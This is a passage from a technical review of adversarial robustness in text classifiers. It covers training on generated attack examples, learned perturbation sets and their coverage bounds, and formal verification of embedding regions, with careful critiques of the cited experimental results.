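| Added training examples | Round 1 | Round 2 (unseen) | Round 3 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler, from round 1 | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
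| BERT-Attack, from round 1 | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation, ordinary pairs | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| Steered generator, ordinary pairs | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation, round 1 | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered generator, round 1 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Without generated examples, the classifier did no better on the second and third rounds than guessing among three labels, which would score about 33%. Adding examples from a generator fitted to the first round raised accuracy on both by 7 to 11 points. Word substitutions brought no consistent gain, as TextFooler and BERT-Attack each lowered accuracy on the second round and raised it by one or two points on the third.

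The TextFooler result is weaker evidence than it seems. After that training, accuracy on ordinary entailment pairs fell to 13% on SNLI and 7% on MNLI. A classifier scores that far below chance only if it gets the labels systematically wrong, so something probably went wrong with the labels or the training. The main evidence that training on word substitutions doesn't help against attacks written by people is therefore the BERT-Attack result.

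This experiment tests the effect of quantity more thoroughly than the others. Longer training on the human attacks alone did not help. Generators fitted to ordinary pairs add machine-written text without imitating any attack. When fitted this way, the direct imitator brought no gain on the later rounds, while the steered generator brought about 1 point on the second round and 4 on the third. Extra text of any kind may therefore account for some of the 10 points the steered generator brought on the third round when fitted to attacks.

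More generated examples helped when the generator imitated human attacks. The classifier trained on the direct imitator's examples scored 31.6% on the second round with 1,000 examples and 39.1% with 850,000.

But the unseen rounds came from the same crowdsourcing process as the first, so the result shows that protection lasts from one round of human attacks to the next, and doesn't test it against a new type of attack. Sinha and colleagues warn that fitting a classifier to human attacks may lower its performance against attacks made another way, such as TextFooler's. Accuracy on ordinary pairs also fell. On MNLI it was 86% before any attack training, 77% after training on the human attacks and 66% after training on the steered generator's examples.

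Label accuracy doesn't explain the gains either. The researchers checked 100 examples from each method and judged 78% of the steered generator's labels correct, 51% of TextFooler's and 39% of the direct imitator's. Yet the direct imitator helped much more than TextFooler, possibly because it reproduced habits of wording that crowdworkers associate with each label and because these habits continued in later rounds. Learning such habits would raise the score without making the classifier better at judging entailment.

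The method helped less on hate speech, where people had attacked classifiers in successive rounds. The table gives AUC when the generators were fitted to round 2.

| Added training examples | Round 2 | Round 3 (unseen) | Round 4 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
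| Steered generator | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Both generators clearly helped on the round they had imitated. Only the steered generator improved on the baseline on the later rounds, and its gain of 0.02 on each was about one standard error. Word substitutions helped slightly on round 2, where half of the examples were small edits of other examples.

It is unclear how many human attacks a defender needs. Sinha and colleagues report gains from as few as 500. But with 500, the classifier trained with the direct imitator scored 30.8% on ANLI's second round, below the 32.5% it scored without the imitator, and improved only on the third round. With 1,024, it improved on both. These figures are supposedly based on 10,000 generated examples, but the result for the full set of human attacks matches the result in another table for 850,000 generated examples.

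The human attacks in the tests had all been written in advance to fool other models. Sinha and colleagues did not ask anyone to attack the improved classifiers, so their results may overstate the classifiers' robustness.

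## What limited transfer implies about the coverage of learned perturbation sets

Besides using a paraphrase generator to supply training examples, researchers can use it to define what a classifier must withstand, by requiring the classifier to keep its label on everything the generator can produce from a text. Such a guarantee covers only the texts the generator can produce, and the transfer experiments give indirect evidence about which texts those are. If training on a generator's paraphrases doesn't protect against TextFooler, one possible reason is that the generator never produces anything like TextFooler's output.

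### From a generator to a perturbation set

A perturbation set S(x) contains the altered versions of an input x on which the classifier must keep its label. For word substitution, a list of allowed synonyms fixes every member of the set, but no such rule exists for paraphrases. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed learning the set from pairs of originals and altered versions. Their experiments are on images, but the definition applies to any kind of input. They train a generator g that takes an input x and a latent code z, a list of numbers that selects one alteration among many. The learned perturbation set is then:

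S(x) = { g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Here ‖z‖ is the length of the code and ε is a chosen radius. A small radius allows only the changes closest to the generator's typical output, and a larger one adds rarer changes. On images, an attacker or a trainer can search within the radius for the most damaging code, using the same gradient methods that find damaging pixel noise.

SCPN roughly fits this definition, with the parse template as the code. With ten templates, the set has at most ten members, and the broken rate measures the classifier's failures on all of them. If a generator's code is continuous, its possible values can't all be listed, so testing ten outputs covers only a sample of the set.

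Wong and Kolter define two properties that a good learned set should have. Let x̃ be a real altered version of x, such as a paraphrase written by a person, and let d be a measure of distance between inputs. The necessary subset property requires the set to contain something close to x̃:

there is an x′ in S(x) with d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ

To measure the smallest δ that works, called the approximation error, they search for the code whose output comes nearest to x̃:

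min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of d(g(x, z), x̃)

The sufficient likelihood property concerns random draws. Codes come from a distribution p_ε limited to the radius, and each output g(x, z) is the centre of a probability distribution over inputs. The average probability of x̃ must reach some level τ:

E over z ~ p_ε of [ p(x̃ | g(x, z)) ] ≥ τ

Worst-case training needs the necessary subset property, and training on random samples needs sufficient likelihood. A set can contain a change that random draws almost never produce. Suppose one code in a million makes a generator write "cutie" for "charming". A thorough search for the worst code could find that sentence, but training on four random paraphrases per text will almost certainly never include it.

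The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder takes the original and its altered version and turns the difference into a code. The generator rebuilds the altered version from the original and the code. A penalty keeps the codes close to a distribution that a third network predicts from the original alone, so that codes drawn from this distribution also give sensible outputs.

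Wong and Kolter prove that a low training loss implies both properties. For the necessary subset property, they show that a code that approximately reproduces x̃ exists within this radius:

ε = B · r + √(K_1 + … + K_k)

Here r is the radius that contains a chosen share of the predicted code distribution, K_i bounds the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the predicted one in dimension i, and B is a constant that depends on the mismatches. As the mismatches approach zero, the radius shrinks to r. As reconstruction becomes perfect, the approximation error approaches zero.

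The theorem assumes a low loss on the altered examples to which it is applied. A generator trained on back-translations may have a low loss on new back-translations but a high loss on TextFooler's output. The theorem would then give no useful guarantee about TextFooler.

### The coverage bound

Let h be the classifier, y the correct label and A(x) the text that an attack makes from x. If h misclassifies A(x), then either A(x) lies inside S(x), which means that S(x) contains a misclassified point, or A(x) lies outside S(x). It follows that:

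P[h(A(x)) ≠ y] ≤ P[h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in S(x)] + P[A(x) is not in S(x)]

The last term is 1 − c, where c is the coverage, the share of the attack's outputs that lie inside the set. Suppose the set contains a misclassified point for 10% of inputs and covers 60% of the attack's outputs. The error under attack is then at most 10% + 40% = 50%. It reaches 50% only if every output outside the set is misclassified and the failures inside the set occur on other inputs. If the classifier classifies 75% of the outputs outside the set correctly, the limit falls to 10% + 0.4 × 25% = 20%.

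Coverage in this formula refers to the text that the attacker finally uses. An attacker who can try ten rewordings needs only one that lies outside the set. If each rewording falls inside with probability 60%, independently of the others, all ten fall inside for only 0.6% of inputs, and the bound allows an error of 100%. To keep the bound at 50%, the set would have to contain about 95% of individual rewordings. Measurements on replayed examples can also overestimate coverage, because when an attacker runs a new search against a classifier that is robust inside the set, the attacks that succeed will tend to lie outside it.

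The bound requires the perturbed input to be in the learned set, while the necessary subset property guarantees only that the set contains a point within δ of it. A small difference in pixels is usually harmless in an image, but "a good film" and "not a good film" can have similar embeddings, so a close reconstruction of a text may have lost the word that decides the label. With only this guarantee, the bound holds only if the classifier keeps its label at every point within δ of the set.

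Wong and Kolter's experiment on CIFAR-10 shows how loose the bound can be. They learned a set from 12 kinds of image corruption, such as fog and blur, and chose three radii at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes. The table treats those percentiles as coverage. This is approximate, because an image whose code lies outside the radius may have a near match inside it. The errors come from attacks on a classifier that Wong and Kolter trained on the worst cases in the set.

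| Radius | Approximate coverage | Error under attack within the set | Resulting bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 25% | 27.9% | 100% |
| 3.9 | 50% | 33.9% | 83.9% |
| 10.2 | 75% | 44.4% | 69.4% |

The classifier's actual error on corrupted test images was 9.7%. A larger radius raises coverage but gives the attacker more ways to succeed inside the set, so the bound is useful only when few corruptions fall outside the set and attacks inside it rarely succeed. An ordinary corruption is also much milder than the worst point in the set, and the classifier evidently handled most corrupted images correctly whether or not the set contained them.

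### Why transfer fails or succeeds

If a classifier trained on a generator's output remains vulnerable to another attack, that attack may use changes the generator can't produce. This is almost certainly why paraphrase training doesn't help against homoglyphs.

The attack may also lie inside the set, in a part that training never sampled. The word-substitution experiment by Jia and colleagues shows this most clearly. The attack used only the allowed substitutes, yet training on random variants protected much less than certified training. The same failure with paraphrases would mean that the generator is adequate but the training procedure is too weak.

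A third possible cause is invalid paraphrases, which teach the classifier wrong labels. A perturbation set that contains them may cover the attack well and still produce a worse classifier. A larger radius or a more thorough search could then do further harm by finding more of them.

Successful transfer is equally ambiguous, as Wong and Kolter's other CIFAR-10 results show. They tested each classifier on the 12 corruptions used in training and on three held-out corruptions, one each from the blur, weather and digital categories. AugMix is a general-purpose image augmentation method. The last two columns of the table give accuracy under attack within the learned set.

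| Training | Unaltered images | Training corruptions | Held-out corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
| Worst-case pixel noise | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
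| Worst cases in the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

AugMix and pixel noise each raised accuracy on the held-out corruptions by almost 15 points, although neither used the learned set. A classifier can therefore improve on changes it wasn't trained on. Training on the learned set raised accuracy by almost 22 points, but this doesn't show that the set contains the held-out corruptions. Testing that would require encoding those images and measuring how well the generator reconstructs them.

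Random sampling did nearly as well as worst-case training on the held-out corruptions and at the smaller radius, but was 12 points behind at radius 10.2. Wong and Kolter found a similar gap when a network had to identify the materials in photographs of scenes under varying light. At the largest radius, accuracy under attack was 24.7% after training on random samples and 35.4% after worst-case training. Sampling therefore left more failures as the set grew, much as random word substitutions protected less on long reviews than on short sentences.

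### Tests that separate the explanations

Three tests can distinguish these causes of failed transfer. The table gives the result that each cause would be expected to produce.

| Cause of failed transfer | Reconstruct the attack's texts | Search the set for failures | Replace sampled training with certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack lies outside the set | Poor match | Few failures | Little gain against the attack |
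| Training only sampled the set | Good match | Many valid failures | Large gain |
| Invalid paraphrases corrupted the set | May match well | Many "failures" whose label has really changed | Little gain, or a loss of accuracy |

The reconstruction test requires texts the generator has not seen, including attack outputs and human-written paraphrases. Researchers encode each text together with its original, search the allowed codes for the one whose output is closest to the text, and report the share of texts for which that output is close enough. People should check a sample of the matches, because the embedding distance can be small even when one of the two texts is missing a "not".

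The alterations, as well as the texts, need to be split into training and test groups. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) randomly splits 200 prompt formats, with half for training, 35% for testing and 15% held out for certificates. These formats are changes of layout, which are much easier to list than paraphrases. The equivalent for paraphrases would be to hold out entire generators and groups of human writers.

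A reconstruction test also needs texts that the set should exclude. With a large enough radius, a powerful generator may reproduce any sentence, which would give perfect coverage of every attack and of every change of meaning too. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a comparison that exposes this problem. For an encoder E, it takes a declared list of edits that keep the meaning, G_inv(x), and one of edits that change it, G_sig(x), and computes:

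R_inv² = max over x′ in G_inv(x) of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖²

R_sig² = min over x′ in G_sig(x) of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖²

If R_sig² is larger than R_inv², a ball around E(x) can contain all the listed rewordings and none of the listed changes of meaning. An encoder that gives every text the same vector has R_inv = 0, which looks like perfect stability, but its R_sig is also 0, so it fails this condition. The comparison covers only the edits on the two lists, so it still depends on how well the lists are written.

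Searching a text generator's codes is harder than searching an image generator's, because text consists of separate words and a small change in the code may change none of them or several. *Label Forensics* (2025) searches by sampling. It adds random noise to a sentence's embedding, decodes the noisy embedding into text and queries the classifier, increasing the noise as long as the share of texts that keep their label stays above a threshold, such as 0.7. At 0.7, up to 30% of the sampled texts may change their label, so the result describes typical outputs and would overstate robustness against an attacker who looks for the worst one.

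### Regions built from altered sentences

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured both robustness and coverage for text. They worked with embeddings instead of searching over sentences. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and a small network classifies the vector. For each training sentence, they embedded altered versions and drew the smallest box containing all the vectors, after rotating the axes to fit the data. They then used a verifier, a program that analyzes every point in a region at once, to try to prove that the network labels the whole box correctly.

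They used two sets of user questions. In one, the classifier has to recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, such as "Are you a robot?", and in the other, medical questions. They built boxes only around questions of these two kinds, because the remaining texts have no common meaning.

For comparison, they drew cubes of a fixed size around each sentence and a single large box around all of them, trimmed to exclude known sentences of the other class. They then made new alterations of the training questions and measured the share that fell inside any of the regions. They call this share generalisability, and it corresponds to coverage. The verifier in this table is ERAN, and the classifier had no robustness training.

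| Region | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: altered texts inside | Medical questions: regions verified | Medical questions: altered texts inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cubes (0.005 in each direction) | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Larger cubes (0.05) | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes from word edits | 1.8% | 47.7% | – | – |
| Boxes from sentence rewrites | – | – | 50.1% | 28.7% |
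| One trimmed box | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% |

The tiny cubes had almost perfect verification results, but on the medical data they contained only 10 of 11,209 altered questions. Boxes fitted to altered sentences were a better compromise. On the same data they contained about as many altered texts as the larger cubes (3,222 against 3,194), and the verifier could prove ten times as many of them.

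Even these boxes gave no guarantee for more than half of the altered robot questions and 71% of the altered medical questions. The figures are also weak evidence about paraphrases, because the altered robot questions contained only character and word edits, and the medical ones mixed such edits with rewrites from Polyjuice, a language model trained to produce variations of a sentence. Casadio and colleagues don't report coverage separately for the rewrites.

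They also compared training on samples with training on worst cases. The next table gives the share of medical regions verified by Marabou, a more precise verifier than ERAN.

| Training | Boxes from character edits | Boxes from Polyjuice rewrites | Accuracy on unaltered test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 64.0% | 61.6% | 94.5% |
| Plus character edits | 37.1% | 49.7% | 93.5% |
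| Plus Polyjuice rewrites | 39.0% | 38.2% | 93.2% |
| Worst cases in character boxes | 77.6% | 76.6% | 95.1% |
| Worst cases in Polyjuice boxes | 81.9% | 82.2% | 93.5% |

Adding Polyjuice rewrites to the training data lowered the verified share of Polyjuice boxes from 61.6% to 38.2%, while training on the worst points in the same boxes raised it to 82.2%. Both methods used the same generator, so its coverage can't explain the difference. The result supports the view that sampled training is too weak. But a verified share measures provable behaviour on entire boxes, including points that no sentence maps to, so accuracy on real paraphrases might have changed differently. On the robot questions, however, adding character edits to the training data raised the verified share of character boxes from 4.9% to 8.5%.

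Worst-case training on Polyjuice boxes protected character boxes better than training on the character boxes did. This is compatible with the finding that paraphrase training doesn't help against character edits, because the classifier here never processes the letters. The sentence encoder placed the mildly misspelt questions near their originals, in boxes of fairly similar size. The edits always kept each word's first and last letters and included no homoglyphs. A homoglyph could move the vector far outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

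The share of boxes verified also depends on the verifier. For the classifier trained on Polyjuice boxes, ERAN verified 57.4% of those boxes, Marabou 82.2% and a third tool 88.4%. The classifier may therefore handle a box correctly even when a tool fails to verify it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes boxes of this kind as a benchmark. Verifying more of the benchmark's boxes does not change how much of the language they cover.

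In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues built boxes from a mixture of character edits, word edits and rephrasings by the language model Vicuna. They report that the verified boxes contained 58.8% of the altered medical questions before robust training and 70.1% after it. But the 15,530 questions counted seem to be the ones used to build the boxes, so each would lie inside its own box by construction. The percentages therefore closely follow the shares of boxes verified, 58.7% and 70.6%, and are not evidence of how well the boxes cover unseen text.

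### Regions that contain other meanings

Verifying a classifier on a box guarantees that it gives the same label to every sentence whose vector falls inside, including any that should have a different label. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which Vicuna rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing no longer asks whether the listener is human. A classifier verified to give the original's correct label throughout a box containing both would be guaranteed to mislabel the rephrasing.

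To measure the problem, they calculated the share of regions that contained a text from the other class or an altered version of one, which they call the embedding error. It was zero for the medical questions and at most 0.09% (3 of 3,400 regions) for the robot questions. The count seems to include only verified regions, while the denominator includes all regions. Even relative to the verified regions alone, the share would be below half a percent.

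This low figure leaves out a more likely source of error, the rephrasings used to build the boxes. Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings from each dataset. They judged the label still correct for 78% and 70% of the robot rephrasings and for 88% and 74% of the medical ones, though they often disagreed about individual sentences and marked some of the remaining cases "unsure". One annotator judged 20% of the robot rephrasings definitely wrong. Each robot question had about four rephrasings, so if errors were independent, 59% of the boxes would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster on ambiguous questions, which would lower that share, but it would still be far above 0.09%. Each wrong rephrasing also stretches its box, which has to contain it.

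Filtering out rephrasings whose embeddings were too far from the original raised the verified share of medical boxes from 70.6% to 73.5%. But the filter uses the encoder whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. It passed 92% of the medical rephrasings, a larger share than either annotator accepted.

Other work suggests why simple shapes in an embedding space fit meaning poorly. Bedratyuk (2026, *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*) made groups of similar sentences from templates and found that curved surfaces described their embeddings better than flat ones. A box around a curved cloud of embeddings also contains space that the cloud doesn't occupy. Adding artificial points from the fitted surfaces did not automatically improve a classifier, so matching the shape of the paraphrases isn't enough to make training useful. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) reports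 that a sentence's embedding is not a linear combination of the embeddings of the statements it contains. Without a simple direction for a given statement, there is no obvious way to cut a box so that it excludes sentences lacking that statement.

In ordinary tests on altered robot questions kept out of training, training on such boxes raised the share the classifier caught from 71.9% to 94.7%, but lowered its precision, the share of its positive answers that were correct, from 94.8% to 81.3%. With the largest encoder, precision fell from 95.5% to 58.5%. All the boxes surrounded questions of the class to be caught, so the classifier may have learned to assign that label too freely, as the retrained spam filter may have. The trade-off was milder on medical questions, where the share caught rose from 89.6% to 95.2% and precision fell from 95.2% to 92.4%.

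### The value of a partial guarantee

The best argument for learned sets is that a guarantee with stated limits is more useful than none. Without a defined set, a claim of robustness to paraphrase means only that certain attacks failed. Defining the set lets other researchers look for failures inside it, measure which attacks it covers and enlarge it when they find a gap.

Sets with a precise mathematical definition also have gaps. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a prediction stays the same for every text that differs from the original in at most d tokens. Anyone can check whether a text belongs to this set by counting the changed tokens. But moving a clause to the front of a sentence can change the token at nearly every position, so the set excludes many harmless paraphrases. It also includes "a dull journey" as a variant of "a charming journey", because only one word differs. A learned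 set may fit meaning better, but its definition is only approximate.

Partial coverage can be enough where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Casadio and colleagues propose placing a small verified classifier in front of a chatbot, to send questions about its identity or about medicine to a system with fixed answers. Missing one of these questions could break a disclosure law or lead to harmful advice, while a false alarm would only be a nuisance. The classifier would still handle questions outside the verified regions, but without a guarantee. It has to be small because the verifiers they discuss handle at most tens of millions of parameters, and even BERT has about 110 million. Their proof therefore begins after the encoder has turned the text into a vector.

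The main objection is that the guarantee applies only to what the generator produces, not to the language as a whole. A generator that always copied its input would give any classifier a perfect robustness score on texts the classifier already got right, and the tiny cubes in the medical experiment came close to this. A narrower generator can make a classifier look more robust without any change to the classifier. The same applies to sampled sets such as the one in *Guarding the Meaning*, since an attacker can use wording that the paraphrasing model would never produce.

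The objection limits the claims that a learned set can support, but it doesn't make the set worthless. A proof can establish that a classifier is robust to everything this generator can write within this radius. A claim of robustness to paraphrase also needs a measurement of how many paraphrases from other generators and from people the set contains, and evidence that the texts inside it keep their labels. The transfer experiments can't supply this measurement, because poor coverage, weak training and wrong labels can all produce the same result. They do give a reason to expect low coverage of types of change other than the generator's own, and for homoglyphs low coverage is almost certain even without a test.
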